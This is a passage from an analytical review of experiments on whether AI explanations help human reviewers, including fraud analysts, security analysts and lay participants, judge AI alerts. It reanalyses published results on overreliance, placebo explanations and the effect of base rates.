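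The two changes cancelled out because the AI was usually right. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of right answers by 2 percentage points and of wrong answers by 10.5. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews and wrong on 8, so participants would judge 0.84 more reviews correctly in the first group and 0.84 fewer in the second, leaving accuracy unchanged. In the invented fraud queue, with 150 true alerts and 850 false ones, the same change would stop 3 more frauds and about 89 more honest payments. An explanation that doesn't affect accuracy in an experiment with a good AI could therefore do harm in a queue of mostly false alerts.

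Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw highlighted words were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could classify these reviews correctly on their own, and the software told them after each answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. This is a kind of selective scepticism, but it depended on participants already knowing the answer and getting immediate feedback.

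People also liked explanations that did not help them. On the beer task, some participants saw highlights from a human expert, which covered both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. They were no more accurate than participants who saw only the AI's confidence, but 70% of them called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of the confidence-only group.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) also found little benefit from explanations. An AI's prediction made people more accurate on two real datasets, but adding an explanation had no significant effect. The paper points out that if explained advice had been compared only with no advice, the explanation would have been credited with the improvement that came from the prediction.

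Later results broadly support Bansal's finding. Extra detail likewise raised acceptance of both right and wrong advice in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues. Guo and colleagues reanalysed data from a sentiment-classification experiment and found that the explanations contained little useful information that people were not already using. By contrast, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved decisions in an experiment on detecting deceptive text. The benefit evidently depends on whether the explanation supplies something people would otherwise miss. Researchers can estimate this by first running the task without explanations.

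### Explanations that expose the error

The maze experiments behind the cost-benefit theory are the clearest laboratory example of an explanation reducing overreliance. Across five studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 731 online participants which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggestion, while the others also saw a highlighted path. When the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall.

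The path made no clear difference in easy mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). In hard mazes (50 by 50), people who saw it accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The estimated effect was 1.74 (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76) on the statistical model's scale, which does not translate directly into percentage points. Participants who saw the path were also more accurate overall in the hard mazes.

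People also accepted more wrong suggestions when the AI gave the same path in words ("left, up, right") instead of drawing it, about as many as when it gave no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the software coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion.

This last result shows that people will reject advice they know to be wrong, but it is hard to apply to a fraud desk. The software could colour the path only because it had the locations of the walls and could use them to identify wrong suggestions. If a bank's software could mark the faulty step in a false alert, the bank would not need to raise the alert.

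Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer in a hard maze earned 50 cents instead of one cent. The path still helped with these bonuses.

### Recent experiments on effort, attitudes and bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence of automation bias. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment in full. Online workers checked values for greenhouse-gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had written the values themselves but told participants on screen that an AI had extracted them. Participants saw no explanations, so the experiment is about checking and provides no direct evidence about factor lists.

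Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Participants who had to enter corrections rejected fewer values, both wrong and right. The safety report mentions only that they missed more errors. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but this difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors. In signal detection terms, the extra work appears to have shifted participants' criterion more than their sensitivity. A fraud desk could produce the opposite shift by requiring a written justification for every alert that an analyst upholds.

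People with unfavourable attitudes towards AI caught more errors and were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct values. Their higher accuracy may be partly due to the mix of cases, since four of the seven values that counted towards the results were wrong. With that mix, rejecting both correct and wrong values ten percentage points more often raises accuracy by 1.4 points without any improvement in judgement. The researchers also did not try to change anyone's attitudes. They measured them in a survey a week before the task, which only 1,230 participants answered.

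Participants caught 82% of spelling errors such as confused digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Many false fraud alerts are of this last kind, since the payee really is new and the phone really is unfamiliar, but the conclusion that they indicate fraud is wrong.

Unlike the payments in the maze study, a bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate 10% of participants had no effect. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that people were already doing their best. Whether the first three values were all right or all wrong also had no effect, so early errors did not make people suspicious of later values.

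In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a warning about the model itself. They asked 48 members of the US public to grant or deny parole to people described in real criminal records, some with altered details. Participants decided alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. Like a factor list, the chart had a bar for each feature, but each bar showed how much that feature contributed to unfairness across all cases.

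Participants agreed with 58.85% of the AI's recommendations without the chart and 56.61% with it (p = 0.305). The 95% interval implied by these figures runs from a drop of about 7 points to a rise of about 2, so a moderate drop remains possible. Accuracy was 59.4% without the chart and 59.8% with it. Participants also found the system harder to use with the chart, rating it 65 out of 100, compared with 73 without it.

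The agreement rate cannot show whether participants were selectively sceptical, and the design gave them little opportunity to be. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts and balanced them against the true outcomes, so a recommendation was no more likely to be right than wrong, and the chart did not indicate which it was.

The title refers to another result, that differences in how participants treated men and women, or Black and white candidates, shrank with the chart. Much of this could be chance, because participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and random gaps between groups shrink as the number of decisions grows. The average gap in accuracy between male and female candidates fell from 24.5 points to 17.2 and then 11.0. If the gap were due only to chance, it would have fallen to about 17.3 and then 12.2. Daish and colleagues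 report that a simulation before the study found no problem of this kind, but the observed gaps are close enough to those expected by chance to leave the result in doubt.

### What pooled results show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. Its search covered January 2020 to June 2023, according to the abstract reprinted by the Living Library. On average, people working with an AI did significantly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. According to MIT Sloan, combinations did better when people alone outperformed the AI. They tended to fall short in decision tasks and showed more promise in creative ones.

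This average covers systems with and without explanations, and many kinds of tasks and participants. It can help a bank decide whether to combine people and AI, but it does not show whether analysts do better with a list than without one.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) analyses 27 articles, three times as many as a 2022 analysis that found a positive effect overall. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people given no advice (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people given advice without explanations (7,706 participants). Feature attributions, similar past examples and counterfactuals (changes to a case that would alter the AI's answer) did not differ significantly in their effects.

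Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result. Studies with a higher risk tended to report larger gains, so the true average benefit may be even smaller. The small average is consistent with the equivalence result that Weerts and colleagues obtained seven years earlier. It doesn't support the idea that explanations generally make decisions much worse, but it doesn't contradict Poursabzi-Sangdeh's finding, because that concerned rare and unusual cases that hardly affect an average.

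The experiments that Haag pooled all involve classification, but they differ in how often the AI was right and how well people could do alone. Overall performance also combines the two effects that Bansal and colleagues separated, so a small gain could come entirely from greater compliance. To be informative for an alert queue, an average would need to pool hit rates and false-alarm rates separately, but many of the original papers report only accuracy or agreement.

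### The limits of lay participants and short tasks

Online workers have little reason to check carefully. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. The other four studies, which found no such evidence, all used experts doing tasks that belonged to their work. When experts did show some bias on familiar tasks, they showed much less of it. This is weak evidence that laboratory experiments exaggerate blind trust, because the studies are few and differ in other ways.

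Experts may also gain more from an explanation, because they can compare it with what they already know. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), a larger share of the lung lesions that radiologists reported were real when the AI's output came with an explanation than when it did not. This measure was not in the study's registered hypotheses, so the result deserves some caution.

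Results can differ between groups even when the AI gives no explanations. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on identifying objects with AI advice. In both samples, people ignored correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, but the rate of switching to a wrong AI answer was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. A single error rate from online workers is therefore a poor predictor of a trained team's error rate.

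The AI was also right in 84% of Bansal's reviews and 80% of the mazes, far more often than in the invented fraud queue. None of the experiments described here varied the base rate to measure its effect.

Another limitation is that the experiments were short. Bansal's participants spent about 13 minutes on their reviews and Daish's about an hour on parole decisions, whereas an analyst sees the same few reasons thousands of times. Over months, someone might learn that "new phone" usually means only that the customer has replaced their phone, or might stop reading the list altogether. Feedback also differs. Bansal's software marked every answer immediately, while a bank may hear of a missed fraud weeks later and may never learn that a customer whose payment it declined was honest.

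Finally, most of these tasks put all the evidence on one screen. Participants could reread a review or trace a path, but could not open another record or call a customer. If a factor list is mainly useful for showing an analyst what to look up, these experiments would not have detected that benefit.

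## Experiments with professional fraud analysts

Three studies tested factor lists on professional fraud analysts. Researchers at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, worked on all three. The same three analysts took part in the first two studies, so those two are not independent.

### Equal numbers of frauds and honest payments

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three experienced analysts to accept or decline 1,300 payments to an online retailer. A random forest model had scored every payment. The researchers sampled only payments with middling scores, which are the hardest for the model to classify and the only ones the analysts normally see. They adjusted the sample so that about half of the payments were fraudulent.

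The analysts worked in three stages. They first judged 200 payments from the payment details and history alone, then another 200 with the model's score as well. In the last stage they also saw an explanation of the score, and judged 300 payments with each of three explanation methods: LIME, TreeSHAP, and TreeInterpreter, which follows a payment through the model's decision trees and credits each factor along the way with the change in the prediction. Each explanation listed the six factors with the largest contributions, with those that raised the score in red and those that lowered it in green.

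| Information shown | Accuracy | Frauds declined | Honest payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.5% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Details, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

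When the analysts could see the score, their accuracy fell by 11 points, to little better than chance. The researchers counted this drop as significant (p = 0.08) because they used a threshold of 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05. With explanations, accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher than with the score alone, but these gains were not significant. The analysts were fastest when they had information from the model, with or without an explanation.

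The analysts declined only 19% to 25% of the payments at each stage, although half were fraudulent. They had probably kept the criterion that suits their daily work, where fraud is much rarer. That criterion greatly lowers accuracy when half the payments are fraudulent. If the analysts had declined the same shares of frauds and honest payments in a queue with 15% fraud, they would have been right about 77% of the time with only the payment details, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations. The study's main finding, that analysts decide most accurately without any help from the model, therefore depends on the artificial base rate.

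### The same analysts with a realistic base rate

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues ran another experiment with the same retailer and analysts, using new payments, and reported it in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024; first version released in 2022). This time 15% of the payments were fraudulent, matching the actual rate, and the analysts could escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Each condition had 500 payments, and two new conditions used meaningless explanations as placebos.

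The researchers also measured errors in money. They estimated that a missed fraud costs the retailer three times the value of the payment, because it has to refund the cardholder, loses the goods and may attract more fraud. Declining an honest payment costs 0.8 times its value. This figure combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing the customer, whose future purchases are worth three times the current one:

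0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8

They divided the total loss by the revenue that perfect decisions would have produced, counting each honest payment at four times its value to include future purchases. For example, suppose 1,000 payments have equal value and 150 are fraudulent. Analysts would miss 76 frauds and decline 102 honest payments at the error rates they had with the score alone. The loss would be 76 × 3 + 102 × 0.8, or about 310, out of a possible 850 × 4, or 3,400. That is 9.1%, close to the 8.9% the researchers calculated from the real amounts.

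| Information shown | Revenue lost | Average time | Accuracy | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 2.2% |
| Details, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 3.2% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 2.8% |
| Details, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 2.6% |
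| Details, score and random factors | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| Details, score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 1.6% |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate, and they escalated less than half as many payments. It did not appreciably reduce the retailer's losses, however. The analysts declined fewer honest payments but missed about as many frauds, and missed frauds account for most of the cost.

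Adding an explanation to the score made no significant difference to losses, accuracy or escalations, but it slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds per payment with TreeSHAP and 14 with TreeInterpreter. These averages appear to include a penalty of 600 seconds for every escalated payment. If so, 6 of TreeSHAP's 16 extra seconds come from escalating one more payment in every hundred, and the other 10 from longer reviews.

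LIME had the highest accuracy and also the highest losses, so a bank that chose its explanation method by accuracy would have picked the one that lost this retailer the most money. However, the differences between the explanation methods were not significant.

### Why the conclusions changed

In the first study, the score appeared to make decisions worse, and explanations appeared to partly offset this. In the second, the score improved decisions but explanations did not. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the change to their more realistic design, and the base rate does explain why analysts no longer did best when judging from the details alone.

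The new money measure cannot explain why the explanations stopped helping, because they did not improve accuracy in the second study either. Escalations were also too rare to have much influence. What changed most was the analysts' performance with the score alone. Their sensitivity can be calculated from the published rates in both studies:

| Information shown | d' in the first study | d' in the second study |
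|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Details and score | 0.18 | 1.16 |
| Details, score and an explanation | 0.49 to 0.68 | 0.93 to 1.12 |

Sensitivity was higher at every stage of the second study than in the first, by about 1.0 with the score alone and by much less with only the payment details. The explanations in the first study therefore looked helpful mainly because the analysts had done so badly with the score alone. Seeing the score also reduced the agreement between those analysts. On a small set of payments that all three reviewed, it fell from 0.41 to −0.02, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

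Jesus and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because the payments had scores near the model's decision threshold, which makes them hard to classify. But most payments in the second study came from the same middle range, and the score helped in that study. The researchers suspect agreement fell so far because the shared set was small and the analysts accepted most payments, so a few disagreements about fraud had a large effect on the measure. The difference in sensitivity between the studies is probably too large to be due to chance in which payments were sampled. The analysts may have needed time to get used to the test conditions, or the adjusted sample may have contained unusual cases.

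The two papers' findings also conflict less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. They write that Jesus and colleagues found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant.

### Signs of blanket scepticism

Accuracy and losses do not show whether the explanations made the analysts selectively sceptical. Amarasinghe and colleagues did not publish sensitivity or criterion, so the last two columns of this table are calculated from their published rates, with a declined fraud counted as a hit.

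| Information shown | Frauds caught | Honest payments stopped | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 48.6% | 18.7% | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Details and score | 49.3% | 12.0% | 1.16 | 0.60 |
| Details, score and TreeSHAP | 38.4% | 10.6% | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 40.5% | 12.1% | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Details, score and LIME | 38.7% | 8.0% | 1.12 | 0.85 |
| Details, score and random factors | 38.7% | 10.0% | 0.99 | 0.78 |
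| Details, score and irrelevant facts | 29.9% | 9.5% | 0.78 | 0.92 |

LIME's false-alarm rate of 8.0% is inconsistent with its published accuracy and precision, which imply a rate of about 8.9%. At that rate, its sensitivity (d') would be 1.06 and its criterion (c) would be 0.82.

The analysts had a stricter criterion with every kind of list, real or meaningless, than with the score alone, and their sensitivity was never higher. This looks like blanket scepticism. In a queue of 1,000 payments with 150 frauds, analysts with TreeSHAP would stop about 12 fewer honest payments than analysts with only the score, but would also miss about 16 more frauds.

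The stricter criterion was worse for this retailer, because a missed fraud costs it 3.75 times as much as a declined honest payment of the same value. With 15% fraud and a d' of 1.16, the best c is about 0.36, so the analysts were already too strict when they had only the score. When they also had the lists, their criterion was even further from the best one.

Each condition contained only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught 37 with the score alone and 28 to 30 with each real explanation method. When the three real methods are pooled, d' is about 0.18 lower than with the score alone (95% interval from 0.55 lower to 0.20 higher), and the criterion is about 0.17 higher (from 0.02 lower to 0.35 higher). Both intervals include zero, so either change could be due to chance.

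The pooled result is still evidence against a large benefit. In the invented queue at the start, selective scepticism raised d' by 0.6, and a gain that large would be well outside the interval. But the interval treats every decision as independent, even though three people made them all. The slowdown in decision times remained after Amarasinghe and colleagues adjusted for differences between the analysts, but no adjustment can show how a fourth analyst would have behaved.

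The order of the conditions is a more serious problem. All three analysts saw the payment details alone first, then with the score added, and then with the explanations, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the placebos. The share of payments they accepted rose from 72% with the details only to 81% with the score, 82–85% with the real explanations, and about 86% with the placebos. Because every analyst followed this order, we cannot tell whether the explanations made them more reluctant to decline payments or they became more lenient as the experiment went on.

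How escalations are counted matters less. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that the senior analyst always decides correctly, so an escalated fraud counts as caught and an escalated honest payment as accepted. If every escalation instead counted as upholding the alert, as in the invented queue, d' would be about 1.07 with the score alone, 0.82 to 0.96 with the real explanations, and 0.68 to 0.98 with the placebos, so the lists would still bring no gain.

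Finally, the retailer's software automatically declines payments that score above 617 out of 1,000 and accepts most of those below 500. The analysts mainly saw payments between these thresholds, where the score is little help in deciding whether to accept or decline. The software would have declined a payment like the one that scored 0.91 in the opening example before an analyst saw it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a list of reasons would make analysts accept a false alert with a high score.

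### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation looks like a real one but contains nothing useful. Researchers use it to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having an explanation at all. Amarasinghe and colleagues used two kinds. Random explanations listed factors picked by chance, and irrelevant explanations listed facts such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address or the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

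The analysts noticed that something was wrong with the placebo explanations. They were much less satisfied with the information they had than when they saw only the score, although the score and payment details were the same. They were also less confident than with real explanations. However, their decisions were about as good with the placebos as with the real explanations, and the retailer's losses were similar.

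The analysts declined fewer payments with either kind of list, which does not fit the theory that people are persuaded by any reason they are given. However, every list could include green factors that counted in the customer's favour, so the lists were not limited to reasons to suspect fraud.

The placebos also slowed the analysts down. Leaving out the apparent penalty for escalations, the analysts spent about 11 seconds longer on a payment with random factors than with the score alone, and 14 or 15 seconds longer with irrelevant facts. The real explanations added between 4 and 11 seconds. Much of the slowdown may therefore come from having another panel on the screen.

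Placebo explanations have had mixed effects in other settings. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a puzzle task in which people were about equally satisfied with placebo and useful explanations, but those who received useful ones scored higher. The placebo group did well while practising with the software's help but badly when solving puzzles alone.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews earlier experiments with placebo explanations. In one, which used a system that recommended healthy choices, placebo explanations changed trust as much as real ones did. In another, meaningful and meaningless explanations led to significantly different levels of confidence. In a third, placebos increased trust only when people thought a human had written them. The fraud analysts' ratings are closest to the second result, perhaps because professionals can easily tell that the seconds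 in a timestamp have nothing to do with fraud.

Explanations do not always raise trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), adding an explanation lowered people's trust in a very accurate classifier and did not change their trust in a very poor one. Some of the explanations reflected the model and others were random.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) ran a placebo test on written explanations, which many fraud systems could now generate from a factor list. A language model turned SHAP values for forecasts of a household's electricity use into short texts. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, judged the forecasts with and without the texts. The texts did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, but the judges were more confident when a text was present, regardless of its content.

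One task was to recognise forecasts based on abnormal inputs, which the forecasting model could not handle reliably. The texts appeared to make the judges worse at this by giving normal-sounding reasons for abnormal cases. That would be a serious weakness in an anomaly detector. However, the judges were language models, and the analysts in the fraud study were no more confident with placebos than with the score alone. Only an experiment with human reviewers could show whether fluent text misleads them more than a list of irrelevant facts.

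### Eight versions of the Shapley value

In the third study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether the kind of Shapley value matters to the person reading it. They compared eight versions that differ in what replaces an absent factor. They trained neural networks to estimate all eight, so that differences between software packages would not affect the comparison.

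Participants reviewed cases in random order, some with no explanation and the rest with one of the eight versions. They saw the model's score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions, short written reasons and the case's data. They then decided whether the case was a risk, and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong and the explanation as clear or confusing.

The table gives odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means no difference from having no explanation. For clarity, 1 means an average rating among the eight versions.

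| Version | What replaces an absent factor | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean baseline | The factor's average | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | Random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | Values from past cases | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | Values from past cases, drawn separately for each factor | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
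| Conditional | Values from past cases similar to this one | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | Values from an altered case with a different result | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from past cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

None of the versions significantly improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise, so this is weaker evidence than the equivalence test by Weerts and colleagues. For the joint-marginal version, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 75% of the time without an explanation, that interval would be consistent with their being right 71% to 84% of the time with one.

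Explanations did not save time on typical cases either. The median review took 16% longer with the zero baseline, 11% longer with the uniform version, and at most 6% longer with the other versions.

All eight estimated odds ratios for decision confidence are above 1, but only the mean, conditional and counterfactual explanations clearly raised confidence. The filtered conditional version probably did too, since its interval lies just above 1. For the other four, the data are compatible with no effect, so the results only partly support the abstract's claim that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence". If people felt strongly confident about 30% of cases without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to about 40%.

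Only 5 of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and only one of the five datasets concerned fraud, although the abstract describes a realistic fraud-detection setting with professional analysts. The other datasets covered maternal health, income and two kinds of credit. The abstract's figure of 3,735 case reviews is the total for all participants and datasets, so the results describe a mixed group judging risk in general. Professionals were faster than the other participants on typical cases, but their accuracy and confidence did not differ significantly.

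### Is higher confidence a sign of automation bias?

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret higher confidence without higher accuracy as a severe risk of automation bias. But automation bias is a failure to check, and a person can feel more confident while still checking just as carefully.

The second fraud study measured both confidence and behaviour. The analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and that share was more than 10 percentage points higher with real explanations. They took longer with all three explanation methods, significantly so with two, and escalated slightly more payments, though not significantly. If they had stopped checking, they should have worked faster and escalated fewer. They also declined fewer payments, so they were not simply accepting the listed factors as proof of fraud.

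Practice alone probably does not explain the analysts' greater confidence. Confidence generally rose during the experiment but fell back when they were given the placebos at the end. The analysts seem to have valued the content of the real lists, even though it did not improve their decisions.

Escalation is a weak test, though, because the analysts rarely escalated payments. With the score alone, they escalated only about 11 of 500, so even a one-third drop would have been hard to detect. Time spent on a case also does not show how the analyst used it, since someone could spend ten extra seconds reading the list instead of checking the customer's history.

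In the third study, participants were much less accurate when the model's score was further from the truth. They may have relied on the model's wrong scores, or the same cases may have been hard for both. They were also less confident about those cases, which suggests that they had some sense of when the model was wrong. But the analysis estimates a single effect for each version across all cases, so it does not show whether explanations made people more likely to accept a wrong score. Comparing how often participants accepted right and wrong scores, with and without explanations, would show this.

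A bank risks mistaking analysts' confidence for the quality of their decisions. If surveyed, analysts in the second study would have favoured the real explanations, although these slowed their reviews and did not detectably improve their decisions.

### Offline measures and human responses

The third study also tested whether computational measures can predict how people respond to an explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing and restoring factors, as Diop did, but they recorded changes in the model's certainty rather than in its score.

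The zero baseline did best when factors were removed, but people found it the most confusing. The filtered conditional version did best when factors were restored, and its attributions were the most concentrated on a few factors, but people also found it confusing. The joint-marginal version, which people found clearest, was unremarkable when factors were removed and tied for last when they were restored.

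The researchers then tested whether the measures for each case predicted its ratings, adjusting for case difficulty and the analyst's experience. None of the standard measures was associated with higher ratings for clarity or confidence. Analysts were less confident when the attributions were more concentrated, which contradicts the common assumption that shorter and more selective explanations are easier to use.

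The display may explain part of this gap. Participants saw only the four largest attributions, so they could not tell whether the remaining importance was spread over two factors or fifty. Concentration depends on the whole list, so it may have had little to do with what they saw.

The neural networks also estimated some versions poorly. The estimated leading factor matched that of a more exact calculation on average only 63% of the time for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual version. These two versions raised confidence the most, so people were often more confident after seeing a leading factor that the more exact calculation would not have put first.

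These findings concern people's opinions of the explanations. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the versions, so the offline measures had no clear difference in performance to predict. The measures may still help engineers find faults in an explanation method.

In the first fraud study, too, analysts' accuracy did not differ significantly between LIME and TreeInterpreter, although the two methods listed largely different factors. LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 factors, and one of them appeared in 90% of its lists, while TreeInterpreter used 107. On average, the two methods shared fewer than a quarter of the factors they listed for the same payment. The analysts thought LIME was less help in deciding quickly, and they were in fact slower with it.

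One kind of offline test did match the results with people. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* used simulated analysts in the same fraud setting and found that no explanation method beat having no explanation. These simulations measure how useful an explanation is for the task instead of how well it describes the model. But so far they have only matched a study that found no benefit, and a simulation that couldn't detect a benefit would have matched it too. A stronger test would be to use the simulations to predict which explanation will help before any analyst sees it.

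## Experiments with security alerts and with clinicians

Fraud analysts gained little from factor lists, but few took part and all of them reviewed payments. Security analysts and clinicians can often inspect the evidence behind a warning directly, in program code or on an X-ray, which might help them use an explanation better. Most experiments with them have tested written or visual explanations, so the results are better evidence on whether explanations help reviewers in general than on whether factor lists do.

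### Alerts about software vulnerabilities

Most programs rely on open-source libraries that other people maintain. If the maintainers fix a security flaw without announcing it, users may not realise they need the update. Sun, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Silent Vulnerable Dependency Alert Prediction with Vulnerability Key Aspect Explanation*, trained a model to recognise these silent fixes. An alert from the model is true if the update fixes a security flaw and false if it is an ordinary change.

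A second model writes a sentence explaining the alert. The sentence describes the type of flaw, its cause, how an attacker could exploit it and the harm that could follow. The reviewer can check this explanation against the code, but it is not a factor list and does not show how the first model reached its decision.

Ten software security students, each with one to three years of work experience, took part in the test. The researchers divided them at random into two groups of five and gave everyone the same six updates, with up to ten minutes for each. The model had flagged all six, but only four were real fixes. Both groups saw the alert and the full code change, and one group also saw the explanation. The table combines the published results for each kind of alert.

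| | Correct with explanation | Correct without | Average time with explanation | Average time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four true alerts | 17 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 106 s | 127 s |
| Two false alerts | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 148 s | 139 s |

Sun and colleagues conclude that explanations help people confirm true alerts but do not help them dismiss false ones. In screen recordings, students spent extra time on the false alerts considering whether the explanation was right. Students with explanations also tended to rate the true alerts as easier, and the false ones as harder, than the other group did.

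The evidence for this asymmetry is weak, and the differences between the groups were not significant. Two of the four true alerts took longer with an explanation. A single alert accounted for most of the time saved, taking 59 seconds with an explanation and 169 without. Fast judgements were also not always correct. Students without explanations judged one true alert in 87 seconds on average, and four of the five got it wrong.

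The explanations may have made students better at telling true alerts from false ones (d' was about 1.3 with explanations and 0.5 without), but the difference would almost disappear if three answers had been different.

If the asymmetry is real, the value of the explanations depends on the share of alerts that are true. The explanations saved about 21 seconds on each true alert and added about 9 seconds to each false one. Two thirds of the alerts in the experiment were true, so the group with explanations was faster overall. In the invented fraud queue, with 150 true alerts and 850 false ones, the same explanations would save about 50 minutes on the true alerts and add about two hours on the false ones. They would save time overall only if more than about 30% of alerts were true.

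Spending longer on a false alert can be worthwhile, since a reviewer who stops to check is avoiding automation bias. But here the explanations did little to help the students tell true alerts from false ones. They were written by a model trained on real fixes, and they described a security flaw even when the update did not fix one. They gave poor checking of user input as the cause in all four true alerts and in one of the two false ones.

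### Suggestions about what to inspect

*ContextBuddy* (2025) presents a tool that suggests which contextual information an analyst should inspect when judging an intrusion alert. The factor list in the earlier branch record example offered the same kind of help. The researchers evaluated the tool with simulated analysts and 13 people, most of whom were not security experts.

The simulations can show whether the suggested information makes alerts easier to classify. They are a poor guide to whether people would follow a bad suggestion, because simulated analysts have no deadlines and no habit of trusting software.

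The human participants classified intrusion alerts and rated their mental effort and their trust in the AI and its explanations. Five of the ten trust items concern distrust, such as being wary of the AI or suspicious of its output. A participant who was rightly wary of a poor suggestion would appear less trusting, so the ratings cannot show whether anyone's trust was justified. Participants rated explanations in every condition, so the experiment does not compare explained alerts with unexplained ones. Any improvement in participants' decisions would support helping analysts choose evidence, but it would not show that analysts benefit from a breakdown of the score.

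### Explanation styles in security operations

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) tested four ways of explaining an AI's recommendations to people who work in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's computer systems and review alerts about possible attacks. Rajhans is a manager at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

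Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each reviewed 16 simulated alerts, four in each of four explanation styles. They classified each alert as a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false positive, and two senior analysts had checked the correct answers beforehand. The simplest style showed only the AI's confidence, so it is the closest to a score without reasons. A second style gave a written rationale of two or three sentences. The counterfactual style described a change that would alter the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats. The hybrid style showed the AI's confidence and let participants open a rationale beneath it.

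| Style | Accuracy | Average time | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) | First judgement changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

The hybrid style's gain of 17 percentage points over confidence alone is far larger than any benefit of explanations in the fraud studies. But Rajhans does not report how often the AI was wrong or how often participants accepted its mistakes, so the gain does not show that participants became selectively sceptical. They could have agreed more often with an AI that was usually right, the problem Bansal and colleagues noticed in earlier experiments.

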